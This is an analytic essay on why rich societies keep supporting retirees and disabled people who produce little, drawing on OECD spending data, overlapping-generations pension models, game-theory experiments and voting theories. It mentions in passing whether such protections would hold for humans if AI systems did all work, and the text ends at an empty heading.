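# Why societies keep supporting members who no longer contribute economically

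## What needs explaining: support for people with nothing to trade

Rich countries tax workers to support people who do not work. The largest transfers go to the old, through public pensions and long-term care (nursing and help with washing, dressing and eating for people who can no longer manage alone). Others go to people whose disability keeps them out of paid work, some of whom have never held a job and never will. Economists, political scientists, anthropologists and philosophers disagree about why these transfers continue.

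Governments keep spending very large sums on pensions, even though they would lose little output directly if they stopped, because pensioners produce little. This is puzzling on the common and rather bleak view that the powerful keep their promises only as long as they need the other party. On that view, an employer treats a skilled worker well because the worker could leave, so the good treatment should end when the worker retires.

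### What rich countries spend

Across the 38 mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cash pensions for old people and for the survivors of insured workers cost an average of 8.1% of GDP in the latest year with data (2021 for most countries), up from 6.7% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*. These pensions account for about 18% of all government spending. Greece and Italy spend around 16% of GDP, while Iceland and Ireland spend under 3%. A low figure doesn't always mean that old people get little. In Iceland, compulsory occupational schemes provide much of their income. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* also counts services such as long-term care and gives an average of 9.4% of GDP in 2023, but it lacks data for seven countries, including the United States.

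Long-term care alone took 1.8% of GDP in 2023, and public sources paid four-fifths of the cost, according to the OECD's *Long-term care spending and unit costs*. The Netherlands spent the most, at 4.1%. Few old people could afford this care themselves. Home care for someone with severe needs costs, on average, nearly three times the median income of older people. In Finland it costs more than seven times that income, but the public scheme reduces the bill to about a fifth of income. Families also provide a great deal of unpaid care, so public spending is, in the words of the OECD's *Health and long-term care*, "only a partial monetisation" of the care old people need.

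Figures for disability are patchier. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on social protection* (2025) puts spending on sickness and disability at 2.7% of GDP across the European Union in 2023. An OECD average published in 2019 is almost the same at 2.8%, with Norway at 6.7% and Japan at 0.9%. By another OECD count, 5.9% of people aged 20 to 64 were drawing disability benefits in 2018.

These transfers have grown as countries have grown richer. In the 17 countries with long records, all public social spending (which includes health, families and unemployment) rose from 7.9% of GDP in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. More growth is coming. A working paper, *Future long-term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries*, projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP, while public pensions go from 8.8% to 10%.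 (The 8.8% covers a somewhat different set of countries and benefits from the 8.1% above.)

### How a pay-as-you-go pension works

Most compulsory public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that the taxes of current workers pay for current retirees' pensions. In return, each worker gets a record of contributions and a rule that turns the record into a future pension. The money for that pension will have to come from people who may still be at school or not yet born. In a funded pension, by contrast, each worker's contributions buy assets that later pay the pension.

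In a pay-as-you-go scheme that just balances, contributions equal pensions, so

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (number of retirees ÷ number of workers).

A promised pension becomes more expensive to fund when there are fewer workers for each pensioner. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) gives 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, 33 in 2025 and a projected 52 in 2050. If everyone aged 20 to 64 worked, everyone older drew a pension and the average pension were half the average wage, pensions would cost workers 11% of their wages at the 2000 ratio, 16.5% at the 2025 ratio and 26% at the 2050 ratio. Governments can limit this increase by raising the retirement age, trimming benefits or getting more people into work.

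Funded public pension schemes have a poor record of staying funded. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*, counted public old-age pensions in at least 166 countries and found no programme in history that had been fully funded for any important length of time. Chile, Germany and Sweden all started with schemes that were supposed to build up a fund, but politicians soon undid the funding. Most retirees with a public pension therefore rely on a promise that is not backed by a fund. The OECD also notes that when governments expanded pensions in the 1960s and 1970s, retirees drew more than they had paid in, and some poorer ones had not had time to build up any pension rights.

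### Leverage, dependence and commitment

*Productive leverage* is the power to win good treatment by threatening to withhold work, goods or skills that others need. The only plumber on an island has a lot of productive leverage. *Other leverage* is power that doesn't depend on production, such as votes, ownership, the ability to do harm, or allies who will act. Tenants who want to renew their lease are civil to their ninety-year-old landlady, even though she hasn't worked in decades.

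*Dependence* here describes the supporter, although people usually call the pensioner the dependant. Supporters are dependent if the supported person could deprive them of something valuable by refusing to cooperate. If a couple can both work only because a grandmother collects their children from school, they depend on her, even if they pay her rent.

A *commitment* is a promise or standing rule that someone keeps even when breaking it would bring material gain at that moment. Someone who repays a friend who has plainly forgotten the loan is keeping a commitment, even if they do it because cheating a friend would feel awful.

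### Four groups who produce little or nothing

Retirees once worked or paid in, so their pensions look a lot like repayment. In 130 of the 139 countries that Sala-i-Martin studied earlier, pension size depends on past wages. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin found only two countries out of 89 where the formula includes income from savings or property, so rich retirees generally get the pension too. Nearly every worker also expects to become a retiree.

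People who became disabled after they started working also contributed, though some for only a few years. The workers who fund their benefits are in effect buying insurance, since an accident or illness could disable any of them too.

Never-contributors are people who have not produced anything and are not expected to, such as people with a profound disability from birth. Insurance explains much less of the support for them, because adult taxpayers already know they were not born with such a disability, although any of them might have a child or grandchild who is.

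Support for children is easier to explain. They produce nothing now, but most of them will later, so even an entirely selfish society would feed and teach them if it planned ahead. Eurostat put spending on family and child benefits at 1.9% of GDP in 2023, excluding spending on schools.

Published totals do not separate people disabled during their working lives from people who never contributed. The OECD's *Public spending on incapacity* includes both congenital disabilities and those caused by a later accident or illness. This is unfortunate, because people who never contributed matter to the argument below out of proportion to their numbers.

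Retirees also differ in how much they contribute. *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen, 2024) draws on Leo Simmons's 1945 survey of 71 mostly non-industrial societies, in which old people earned pay by minding children, processing food and giving technical or administrative advice. Elderly Navajo earned something from their knowledge of magic songs and charms. Among herders and farmers, many old people held land or livestock, which gave them a different sort of power. Ownership still matters today, since a United Nations report that Baker and Jacobsen cite found that old people live mainly on income from assets in the United States and the United Kingdom, and on public transfers in much of Europe. Many old people also still work for little or no pay. Slovenia now lets pensioners register as family caregivers, for compensation of up to 1.2 times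 the minimum wage.

Pension rules have pushed old people out of work. Nearly every public pension programme that Sala-i-Martin examined in the 1990s cut benefits for old people who went on earning. Between 1939 and 1959, an American retiree who earned one dollar over a fairly low limit lost the whole benefit. This deepens the puzzle in one respect, because governments were paying people to give up whatever leverage their work still gave them. But Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin also raise the possibility that such rules existed to pass jobs on to younger and more productive workers, in which case the old still had their jobs to trade. Governments have since moved to keep people working longer. Denmark, for example, will raise its retirement age to 70 from 2040.

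"Nothing to trade" is a fair description of someone very frail in a nursing home, but a poor one of a healthy 67-year-old who owns a house and looks after two grandchildren.

### The argument

The argument under examination concerns retirees, people disabled after a working life and never-contributors, and leaves children out:

1. These people lack productive leverage.
2. They have no other leverage.
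3. Their supporters expect nothing back.
4. Support continues.

So commitments can outlast dependence.

If the first three premises are true, supporters would be materially better off if they stopped paying. If they continue anyway, they are keeping a commitment. The conclusion is only that commitments *can* outlast dependence, so one clear case would be enough to establish it. The size of pension budgets is therefore less important than it looks. Spending eight percent of GDP on people who vote, own houses and belong to a group that the payers will soon join is weak evidence. Spending a much smaller sum on profoundly disabled adults with no family would be stronger evidence.

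Support for people who never contributed can show that commitments exist without dependence, but it can't strictly show that they survive the loss of dependence, because nobody ever depended on those people's work. Retirees are a much better example of commitments that "outlast" dependence, but they are also the people for whom premises 2 and 3 look least plausible.

Premise 4 also needs qualifying. Pension spending has risen by 1.4 percentage points of GDP since 2000, but the OECD cites an estimate that ageing alone would have added 2.5 points by 2017 (higher employment took 1.1 points off), so the rise reflects a larger number of old people and doesn't show that each of them is better off. Support for these groups as a whole has clearly continued, but any particular payment is much less secure. The OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits* lists a string of recent cuts, including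 a British law of 2025 that reduces a means-tested disability payment for new claimants from the equivalent of 112 euros a week to 58.

The same question would arise for humans if AI systems came to do all the work that people now do. Human labor would then give people no leverage over those systems or whoever controlled them. Would any of the mechanisms that now protect the old and the disabled still protect humans, or does each depend on something humans would have lost?

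Most proposed explanations for human support imply that one of the premises is false. They are compatible, and several may well apply to a single pension, which makes it hard to tell how much any one would explain alone.

- Deferred exchange: workers support the old now because they expect to receive support later from people who are not yet working, so premise 3 is false (they do expect something back, only from somebody else).
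- Votes: old people and the relatives of disabled people can vote out a government that cuts benefits, so premise 2 is false, at least in democracies (public pensions exist in non-democracies as well).
- Legal entitlement: the law can protect a claim to support against later decisions to withdraw it, and premise 2 then fails because the courts are allies who will act, for as long as governments obey them.
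- Kinship: people look after relatives out of attachment, which leaves the premises alone, but a relative who will protest on someone's behalf is an ally (against premise 2), and a relative hoping for an inheritance expects something back (against premise 3).
- Fear of being next: people refrain from dispossessing a weak group because someone could later use the precedent against them, so premise 3 is false, since their restraint buys them some safety.
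- Moral norms: people help those they judge deserving, by need, blame, past contribution and belonging, and unless they do it for the sake of their reputation (which would count against premise 3), all four premises stand and the conclusion follows.

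## Deferred exchange between generations

Workers who pay for today's pensions will get nothing back from today's pensioners, most of whom will be dead by the time those workers retire. Economists can still explain the payment as self-interest. On their account, workers support current pensioners in exchange for a pension from the next generation of workers. If that is why workers pay, support for retirees is not an example of a society's commitment to people outlasting its dependence on them.

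Deferred exchange depends on the next generation, which never agreed to it. When its members start work, old people will have nothing to offer them, so it isn't obvious why they would support the old.

### Samuelson's model

Economist Paul Samuelson's *An Exact Consumption-Loan Model of Interest* introduced the standard model in 1958. In its simplest version, everyone lives for two periods, youth and old age. A new generation arrives each period, so one young and one old generation are always alive together. People produce a lot when young and very little when old. Goods spoil, so nobody can save them for old age.

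Private trade doesn't help people provide for old age. The old want some of the young people's goods now but will die before they could repay them. The young would give up some goods now to have more later, but the people who will have goods to spare then haven't been born.

Suppose each person has 9 units of food when young and 1 when old, and that wellbeing in each period is the square root of what the person eats. Square roots make an extra unit worth more to a hungry person. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.41, while going from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. If nobody shares, lifetime wellbeing is √9 + √1 = 4. If every young person gives 4 units to an old person, everyone eats 5 units in both periods, and lifetime wellbeing rises to √5 + √5 = 4.47.

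Every generation gains, even though there is no more food than before. The people who are old at the start gain the most, since they ate 9 units when young and now receive 4 without having given any up. Real schemes began in much the same way, with early retirees drawing more than they had put in. Nobody ever has to make up for this gain as long as each generation is followed by another that supports it. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, therefore attributes the market's failure in this model solely to time having no end.

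### The pension game

A transfer of 4 is a good policy for all generations taken together, but each generation chooses only for itself. Peter Hammond (1975), in *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism*, treated the choice as a game in which players move one after another and each decides once whether to support the player before. A young person who cares only about food compares four possible lives:

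| When young | When old | Lifetime wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| pays 4 | receives 4 | 4.47 |
| pays 4 | receives nothing | 3.24 |
| keeps everything | receives 4 | 5.24 |
| keeps everything | receives nothing | 4.00 |

Refusing is better by 0.76 whatever the next generation does. If the next generation's decision has nothing to do with this one's, nobody pays.

Suppose everyone follows the rule of paying the old if every earlier generation paid, and otherwise paying nothing. A young person then gets 4.47 by paying and 4 by refusing. The rule is *self-enforcing*, meaning that people follow it without an outside enforcer because each does better by complying. Game theorists call it a grim trigger because a single refusal ends all payments forever. The threat to end payments is credible because, after a refusal, the next young person expects no pension either way and so loses nothing by refusing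 too.

In this account, workers support the old even though the old have no leverage over them, because the workers will depend on the next generation of workers when they are old themselves.

Nobody can be certain of a pension forty years away. Suppose a young person thinks the next generation will pay with probability *p* if she pays now, and will certainly not pay if she refuses. Paying leaves her 0.76 worse off when young, and a pension would leave her 1.24 better off when old. So paying is worthwhile only if 1.24*p* is at least 0.76, meaning *p* must be at least about 62%.

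That condition is harder to meet if the next generation might support her even after she refused to pay, because paying must then raise her chance of a pension by at least 62 percentage points. In this theory, a worker who feels certain of a pension whether or not she pays has no reason to pay for anyone else's.

Workers need less confidence in the scheme to support a smaller pension. With a transfer of 2 units the threshold drops to 48%, and for very small transfers it approaches one third, because a young person misses the first units she gives up the least and an old person benefits most from the first units received. If each generation is half the size of the one before, someone who gives 4 units receives only 2, and her lifetime wellbeing is 3.97, slightly worse than with no scheme. If she gave 2 and received 1, it would be 4.06, which is still better than no scheme. The ageing that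 rich countries expect therefore reduces the transfer that selfish workers would accept, but does not necessarily eliminate it.

Jacques Crémer (1986), David Salant (1991), Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Lones Smith (1992) proved much more general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. Roughly, almost any arrangement that leaves every player better off than acting alone can be self-enforcing if people's lives overlap for long enough and they care enough about the future. Crémer studied organisations, which can last indefinitely although every member eventually leaves. A junior member works hard partly because the organisation will still be there, with new juniors, when she is senior.

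This generality is also a weakness. Universal refusal and countless arrangements in between are self-enforcing too, so the theory shows that support is possible but doesn't predict it. *Intergenerational Political Economy* (Shubik, 1980) raises the same problem. In its model, people live for three periods and only the middle-aged have food, 3 units each. If they consider only their present situation, they keep all of it and get a lifetime wellbeing of 1.73. If they support their children and parents on condition that their own parents did the same, everyone gets 3, and someone who breaks the rule gets at most 2.73. But Shubik reaches the same equal sharing by several other routes, including love between the generations, money that the old have saved, land that they own and can rent out, and a referendum on taxing the middle-aged. Any of these could explain why old people get fed, so the fact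 that they do doesn't show that deferred exchange is the reason.

### A known last generation

Suppose everyone knows that generation 100 will be the last. Its members will get no pension whatever they do, so they keep their 9 units. Generation 99 can foresee this. Its members would end up with 3.24 if they paid and 4 if they refused, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so nobody ever pays, even though nearly everyone would have gained from a scheme that ran to the end.

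An uncertain end does far less damage to the pension scheme than a known one. If each generation thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the last, it still sees a 90% chance of receiving a pension and keeps paying. In the worked example, the chance of being the last generation could rise to 38% before the scheme collapsed.

So what kills the exchange is a date. A government that announced it would close a pay-as-you-go scheme in 2080, with no compensation for the last people to pay in, should on this theory lose the payers' support long before 2080. (This assumes that people reason through a long chain of steps about other people's reasoning, which is a lot to assume.)

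### What the young can see

The grim trigger also requires each generation to know what every earlier generation did. A rule that requires less memory, such as paying the old if they themselves paid when young, whatever happened before that, sounds fair but fails.

If the present old refused to pay their own parents, the rule tells the young to punish them by withholding payment. But the next generation will see only that these young people didn't pay, not why, and will punish them in turn. Punishing the old would therefore leave the young with 4, while forgiving and paying them would leave the young with 4.47, so they forgive. The old could foresee this when they were young, so they knew they could keep all their food and still collect a pension, for a total of 5.24. Nobody has a reason to pay once the punishment is no longer believable.

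*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) shows that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out transfers when each person follows a definite rule. Transfers can survive if people partly randomise. In the worked example, the young might always pay an old person who paid when young, and have a 38% chance of paying one who refused. Paying then raises a young person's chance of a pension by 62 percentage points, which is just enough to make them indifferent between paying and refusing, and so willing to treat the old according to their record.

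This balance is delicate, because even a slight private reason to prefer giving or refusing, such as a mild dislike of parting with food, is enough to break the tie. People then act on that reason and ignore what the old did, so past conduct no longer affects what anyone receives in old age, and transfers fall to nothing. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, similarly finds that cooperation breaks down in certain classes of games if newcomers see only recent history.

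This is less of a problem for national pension schemes, because laws, budgets and contribution records survive for decades and anyone can check whether earlier workers paid. Motives are harder to establish. A later generation may not be able to tell whether workers cut pensions to punish a broken promise or just to lower their taxes, and the theory requires later generations to treat those cases differently.

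### Pension games in the laboratory

When the exchange works, nobody refuses to pay, so nobody observes the punishment that is supposed to sustain it. Ordinary pension data are therefore a poor test of the theory. Experiments in which people play the exchange as a game can test it better.

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, recruited 77 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands to play Hammond's game for money. Players were placed in a line and made at most one choice each, knowing all the choices before theirs. Choosing A supported the previous player, and choosing B did not. A player who chose A earned 50 guilders if the next player also chose A and 15 if the next player chose B. A player who chose B earned 70 guilders if the next player chose A and 30 if the next player also chose B. After each choice there was a 90% chance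 that another player would follow, so nobody knew who would be last. The instructions used neutral wording and did not mention pensions or cooperation.

If later players punish any B, choosing A is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting an A in return is at least 43%, so conditions in this game were somewhat more favorable to the theory than in the worked example. Even so, only 5 of 31 choices (16%) were A. In all five cases, the next person chose B and the player who had chosen A received the minimum.

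Before playing, participants also wrote down a complete strategy, saying what they would do after any possible history. These strategies are the most informative part of the experiment because they show whether people had thought of the punishment rule. Most hadn't. Of 39 participants, 28 planned to choose B regardless, 5 planned to choose A regardless, and only 2 wrote anything like a trigger strategy.

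The experimenters then gave another group advice, which they attributed to an earlier participant. It described the grim trigger and explained why following it would be in everybody's interest if everybody did. Supportive choices rose to 11 of 30, or 37% (p = 0.06). Twenty of the 38 people in this group wrote a strategy that included some form of punishment. Eight adopted the recommended strategy and twelve invented their own, which were usually more forgiving. But 16 still planned to refuse whatever happened.

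Those 16 were enough to make the scheme fail. Offerman and colleagues simulated a million random orderings of the submitted strategies. Without the advice, support stayed at around 18% throughout. With it, support started at 37% but soon fell to 7%, because each unconditional refuser caused everyone following a trigger strategy to refuse too. Replacing the grim trigger with a rule of copying the previous player raised the final level only to 9%. A subtler rule, which spares people who refuse as a punishment, raised it to 23%.

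Giving did not pay off in the advised group either. People who chose A, the supportive option, earned 36 guilders on average, while those who chose B earned 42.50. Giving support raised the chance of receiving it from 29% to 60%, but this was not enough to make up for the cost. A selfish player who fully understood both the theory and the other players would therefore have refused to give.

The 1998 working paper and the published article describe the effect of the advice differently. In the working paper, a slight majority of the advised group used trigger-like strategies. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), most participants "still employed safe history-independent strategies" even after the recommendation. Only 18 of the 38 strategies in the 1998 figures ignored history, so the article presumably counts strategies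 differently or draws on different data. Both versions report the more important result, that explaining the self-enforcing rule to people did not get them to sustain it.

One small result poses a different problem for the theory. Five of the eight people who had adopted the grim trigger on paper chose A when their turn came, even though someone before them had refused and their own strategy called for B. Perhaps they found the punishment too harsh once they faced it. But deferred exchange only works if people are willing to leave the old without support when the old have broken the rule.

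Other experiments found much more giving. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1995), in *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, varied whether later players could see what earlier ones had given. Players made fairly high voluntary transfers, even after gaining experience with the game. Monitoring made little difference, and there was only weak evidence that players rewarded generous predecessors. The monitoring game in van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, also had a finite number of generations, so support was not an equilibrium in that game, as Offerman and colleagues point out.

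These results count against self-interest as the explanation, because people gave little in the game where it could sustain support and a fair amount in the game where it should have made support collapse. Differences in the stakes probably don't explain this, since a standard index of how far payoffs favour cooperation is similar for the two games (0.36 and 0.39). Repetition might explain some of it, because the Tilburg players chose once while van der Heijden's played several times. Her team suggests that people treated the transfer like a contribution to a common pot. Giving increased the total, and many people will give up something for that whether or not they expect to get it back.

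Self-interest also influenced players' choices. In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997), players could also save for their own old age. They gradually shifted from transfers to savings, apparently because saving was safer than depending on strangers, even though the shift lowered their average earnings. Some giving continued, however, and the link between what players gave and what earlier players had given did not weaken significantly.

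In *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, Güth, Offerman and colleagues studied players grouped into families who could make grants to children or support the old. A compulsory pension spread part of the benefit of the grants across other families. When the compulsory transfer was higher, players cut grants to children but not support for the old. This also suggests that people notice who receives the returns on their grants.

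More recently, Xu and Potters (2018) tested Crémer's theory of organisations in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*. Some of their two-member organisations replaced one member at a time, and others replaced both at once. Only the first kind has the overlap that lets a newcomer continue or punish earlier behaviour. Newcomers in those organisations responded to the history, as the theory predicts, but cooperation hardly rose.

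In laboratory experiments, people mostly do not give for the reason proposed in the theory. Some respond to their predecessors' conduct, but too weakly for givers to gain overall, and much of the giving needs a different explanation.

The laboratory setting, though, leaves out much that might help. Players could not talk to each other, and Offerman and colleagues suggest that communication between generations might make support easier to sustain. More importantly, real workers do not decide each month whether to pay for pensions, because the tax is compulsory. A generation would have to refuse collectively through its government, where a few refusers cannot end the scheme on their own and pensioners also vote. Deferred exchange is a more believable explanation for why workers tolerate a pension law than for why an individual would send money to an old stranger.

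### How much the young will pay when they can default

Real generations face different circumstances, unlike those in the worked example. A financial crash may reduce older people's savings while making assets cheaper for the young, and a pandemic may harm younger workers most. Both generations would benefit from sharing such risks, but only if the luckier one compensates the other.

*Intergenerational Insurance* (Lancia, Russo and Worrall, 2024) works out the best arrangement possible when any generation can default. In the model, the old never pay the young, however rich they are, because they will not live to be repaid. The young pay the old only if the pension they are promised leaves them at least as well off over their lifetime as they would be outside the arrangement, and only if they expect the next generation to honour that promise.

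Transfers from young to old are worthwhile only if the young start out with enough of the total income. Without risk or growth, their share must exceed 1/(1 + β), where β is the weight people put on wellbeing in old age relative to youth. If people weigh both equally, the young need more than half. In a society where the old already hold most of the income, deferred exchange gives the young no reason to pay them more.

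To show the effect of risk, we can let a coin toss decide in each period of the worked example whether the young have 9 units and the old 1, or both have 5. (Lancia and colleagues use logarithms instead of square roots, but the logic is the same.) Under full insurance, everyone would eat 5 units in every period, so the young would give the old 4 units in the unequal periods and nothing in the equal ones.

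The young won't accept that. In an unequal period, paying 4 lowers their utility by 0.76. They have only a 50% chance of needing a pension themselves, because the next period may be an equal one, and this is below the 62% threshold even though everyone can be trusted completely. They are therefore tempted to default when the old need them most.

The young can be kept in the scheme by asking them for less or by promising them more. They would give 2 units, because that is worthwhile with only a 48% chance of receiving the same help in old age, but the old would then have 3 units instead of 5. Alternatively, the young could give the full 4 units, and the next generation could owe them about 1.4 units even when both generations have 5. That makes giving just worthwhile, but it adds to the burden on the next generation, which must also get enough out of the scheme.

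Under the second arrangement, the pension in an equal period depends on what happened earlier. The old receive 1.4 units if they paid for an unequal period when they were young, and nothing otherwise, although the economy looks identical in both cases. This illustrates the main result of Lancia and colleagues. When full insurance is impossible, the best arrangement combines smaller transfers now with larger promises for later, so a shock to one generation also affects the generations after it. These effects eventually end, because at some point a generation is clearly willing to pay and the promises reset.

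Deferred exchange protects the existence of a pension much better than its amount. The best self-enforcing scheme still gives the old too little in some periods, even when everyone follows it. Lancia and colleagues also warn that the living standards of the young have worsened relative to those of the old in many advanced economies, which may make future generations less willing to contribute.

### Payers must expect to become recipients

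All of these models assume that the people who provide support expect to need it themselves one day, and this assumption matters more than the details of punishment or memory. Workers expect to grow old, and an AI system that expected to become obsolete might reason similarly. Someone who will certainly never need the support gains nothing from the exchange, however reliable the next generation is.

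Disability that begins during working life passes this test. Suppose one worker in twenty will become disabled and have 1 unit of food instead of 9. If each of the other nineteen gives 0.2 units, the disabled worker gets an extra 3.8. Giving lowers a healthy worker's wellbeing by about 0.03, while the extra food raises the disabled worker's by 1.19. Before anyone knows who will become disabled, each worker expects to gain nearly twice as much wellbeing as she expects to lose, so a selfish person would join.

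Disability from birth fails it, because taxpayers already know that they escaped it. The cost is still 0.03 and the expected gain has disappeared.

The best defence of deferred exchange is that people may have disabled children. A couple planning a family face a small risk of very large care costs, and a public scheme insures them against it. This gives them a selfish reason to contribute, which may be important for some taxpayers. But it doesn't apply to people who have no children and intend to have none, or to those whose children have already grown up healthy. Grandchildren extend the argument somewhat, mainly to people who would feel bound to pay for their care, but much of those people's reason to contribute is attachment to their family.

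Another reply appeals to what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position. Franziska Tausch's doctoral thesis reviews experiments in which groups chose a rule for sharing income before learning what each member would get. In one by Norman Frohlich and colleagues (1987), nearly everyone chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off. Caution could explain the guarantee. So people do want insurance against a bad starting position if they are asked before they know it, but taxpayers decide afterwards. In another experiment Tausch describes, by Durante and Putterman (2009), people with a personal stake set tax rates that favoured themselves, and did so more when they knew their position than when they were unsure of it. An agreement that people would have made gives them a moral reason to support never-contributors, which is different from expecting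 a return.

Under the folk theorems, a self-enforcing rule can also include anything that leaves the payers better off than having no scheme. Suppose young people must pay 4 units to the old and 1 unit to never-contributors, and anyone who skips either payment loses her pension. A young person who complies gets √4 + √5 = 4.24, which is more than the 4 she would get alone. The required payment to never-contributors could rise to almost 1.9 units before she would rather leave.

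Deferred exchange could sustain support for people who never contribute once the bargain includes it, but it doesn't explain how that support came to be included. Every payer in every generation would be better off under the same rule without this support (4.47 instead of 4.24), and the people who receive it have nothing to offer in return. If payers do keep it, they must either care about these people for some other reason or be accountable to someone who does.

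## Votes as a substitute for productive leverage

Old people can't go on strike, but in a democracy they can vote. In the 1992 American election, turnout was 70% among people over 65 and 39% among those aged 18 to 20 (Van Parijs 1998, *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*). If those votes protect pensions, then premise 2 of the argument (that supported people have no other leverage) is false for retirees.

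Pensioners are a minority. As Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin point out, the median-age voter is a taxpaying worker, so workers could outvote the old and keep the money that funds pensions. Any theory based on votes has to explain why enough workers side with the old.

### The middle-aged voter's sum

Edgar Browning argued in 1975 that a worker's past contributions are gone whichever way she votes, so at an election she compares only what she still has to pay with what she will collect. That comparison becomes more favorable as she ages.

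Suppose people vote from the age of 20, work until 60 and die at 80, with equal numbers at every age. There are then two workers for each pensioner, so if each worker pays $1,000 a year, each pensioner can receive $2,000. Half the voters are over 50. A voter who is exactly 50 has $10,000 left to pay and $40,000 to collect.

This flatters the scheme a bit, because she could have saved her contributions and earned interest. If savings earn 2% a year above inflation, the sums are worth the following at the time of the vote:

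| Age | Value of remaining payments | Value of future pension |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $27,600 | $15,000 |
| 35 | $19,700 | $20,100 |
| 50 | $9,100 | $27,100 |
| 60 | nothing | $33,000 |

The scheme wins easily because three-quarters of the voters are older than the break-even age of about 35, even though everyone who joins at 20 would do much better over a whole lifetime by saving.

Real voters face similar sums. Galasso and Profeta (2002), in *The political economy of social security*, report Galasso's calculation of the return that the median American voter, aged 44, could expect from Social Security (the US public pension) at several presidential elections. It almost always beat the return on other investments. Boskin, Perez and Bennett (2019), in *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform*, estimate that 40% of American voters lose from Social Security over their lifetimes, but fewer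 than 10% lose if they count only future taxes and benefits. (This assumes that the present rules continue, which the system can't afford.)

Ageing strengthens this majority even as it makes the scheme harder to pay for. The median age of Belgium's electorate was about 41 in 1980 and 45 in the late 1990s, and Van Parijs gives a projection of 56 for 2050.

### Why workers don't suspend pensions for a year

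Browning assumed that people vote once and the result binds everyone forever, but real parliaments can reverse earlier votes. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin ask what would happen if someone proposed suspending the scheme for one period and then restoring it. In the example above, every worker would save $1,000 and still get a full pension later. Workers are two-thirds of the voters, so a selfish electorate would pass the suspension, and would presumably pass it again the next year.

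Later economists answered by applying the grim trigger from the previous section to elections. In a model by Thomas Cooley and Jorge Soares (1999), the first voters choose a tax rate, and later voters can only keep the scheme or scrap it. In a model by Michele Boldrin and Aldo Rustichini (2000), the first generation takes all the gains and leaves later generations only just willing to continue.

Both teams add a second motive. People who expect a pension save less, so there is less money to invest in machines and buildings. Workers with less equipment produce less, and their wages fall. But because capital is scarcer, each dollar of it earns more. Someone with large savings may therefore vote for a pension that is itself a poor investment, because it raises the return on those savings. Galasso and Profeta note that nobody had yet tested how much this effect matters in practice.

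In the simplest of these models, with one young and one old generation in a growing population, the young are the majority, so the votes of the old can't change the result. The old have no leverage, as in the pension game. In Browning's model, the votes of the old help make up the majority, but they win only because the middle-aged are also voting for their own retirement.

### The old and the low-paid

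In Guido Tabellini's model, workers care a little about their parents and don't have to expect anything in return for funding pensions. The tax rises with earnings, while every pensioner gets the same pension.

Suppose there is one worker per pensioner, the average wage is $20,000, and a 10% tax funds a pension of $2,000. A cleaner who earns $10,000 pays $1,000, and her mother gets $2,000. If the cleaner values a dollar for her mother as much as 60 cents for herself, the pension is worth $1,200 to her and she votes for it. She wouldn't give her mother money privately, because each dollar she gave would be worth only 60 cents to her. A manager who earns $40,000 and feels the same about his own mother pays $4,000 for the same pension, so he votes against it. Since most people earn less than the average wage, the old can find many allies among workers.

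Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin raise several objections. The old made up less than a quarter of American voters, so most members of a bare majority would be low-paid workers, and those workers should get at least as much from the scheme as the old do. In fact, pensions redistribute far more between ages than between incomes. Among countries at a similar level of development, those with more inequality don't have larger pensions. The coalition of the old and the low-paid also looks unstable, because well-paid workers could offer the low-paid a better deal to change sides.

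The first objection is weaker in older countries. In the German figures, the old were already a third of voters, so they would outnumber the low-paid in a coalition of the two with a bare majority. Boskin and colleagues also find that differences within generations matter. In their simulations of American referendums on pension reform, age and income together determine which reforms a coalition can block.

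### Political strength from not working

*Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) offers the explanation that gives retirees themselves the most power. A 40-year-old nurse cares about pensions, but she also cares about nurses' pay and working conditions, so a politician can win her vote on those issues even if he disappoints her on pensions. A retired nurse has far fewer other concerns that could make up for that disappointment. Retirees are therefore politically strong because they don't work, whereas productive leverage depends on working.

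The single-mindedness model would explain a puzzle from the first section, why so many pension schemes cut the benefits of old people who went on earning. The rule is puzzling if the old won the political contest, because it punishes them for working. In the model, the rule keeps old people retired, which keeps them focused on pensions, and that focus wins them larger pensions. None of the other three accounts explains the rule.

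The evidence on growing political power is less convincing. Between 1950 and 1996, the share of Americans aged 65 or over grew by a factor of 1.6, while federal spending on them grew from 1.3% of GDP to 9.1%. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin attribute the difference to increased political power. But in 1950 Social Security was only 15 years old and Medicare, the public health insurance for old people, didn't exist, so some of the growth came from new programmes taking on recipients. Their own figures for the 1890s also count against their explanation. Pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War cost 1.2% of national income and went to 1.5% of the population, which made them about as generous per recipient, relative to incomes at the time, as all spending on the old in 1996.

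In an earlier version of the theory, workers don't fight the old very hard because they expect to be old themselves. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin predict that other groups with low earnings will meet more resistance, since few high earners expect to join them. This problem is extreme for disabled people who have never contributed economically. They have no job to distract them from politics, but there are few of them, and some can't follow politics at all.

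### Pensions without elections

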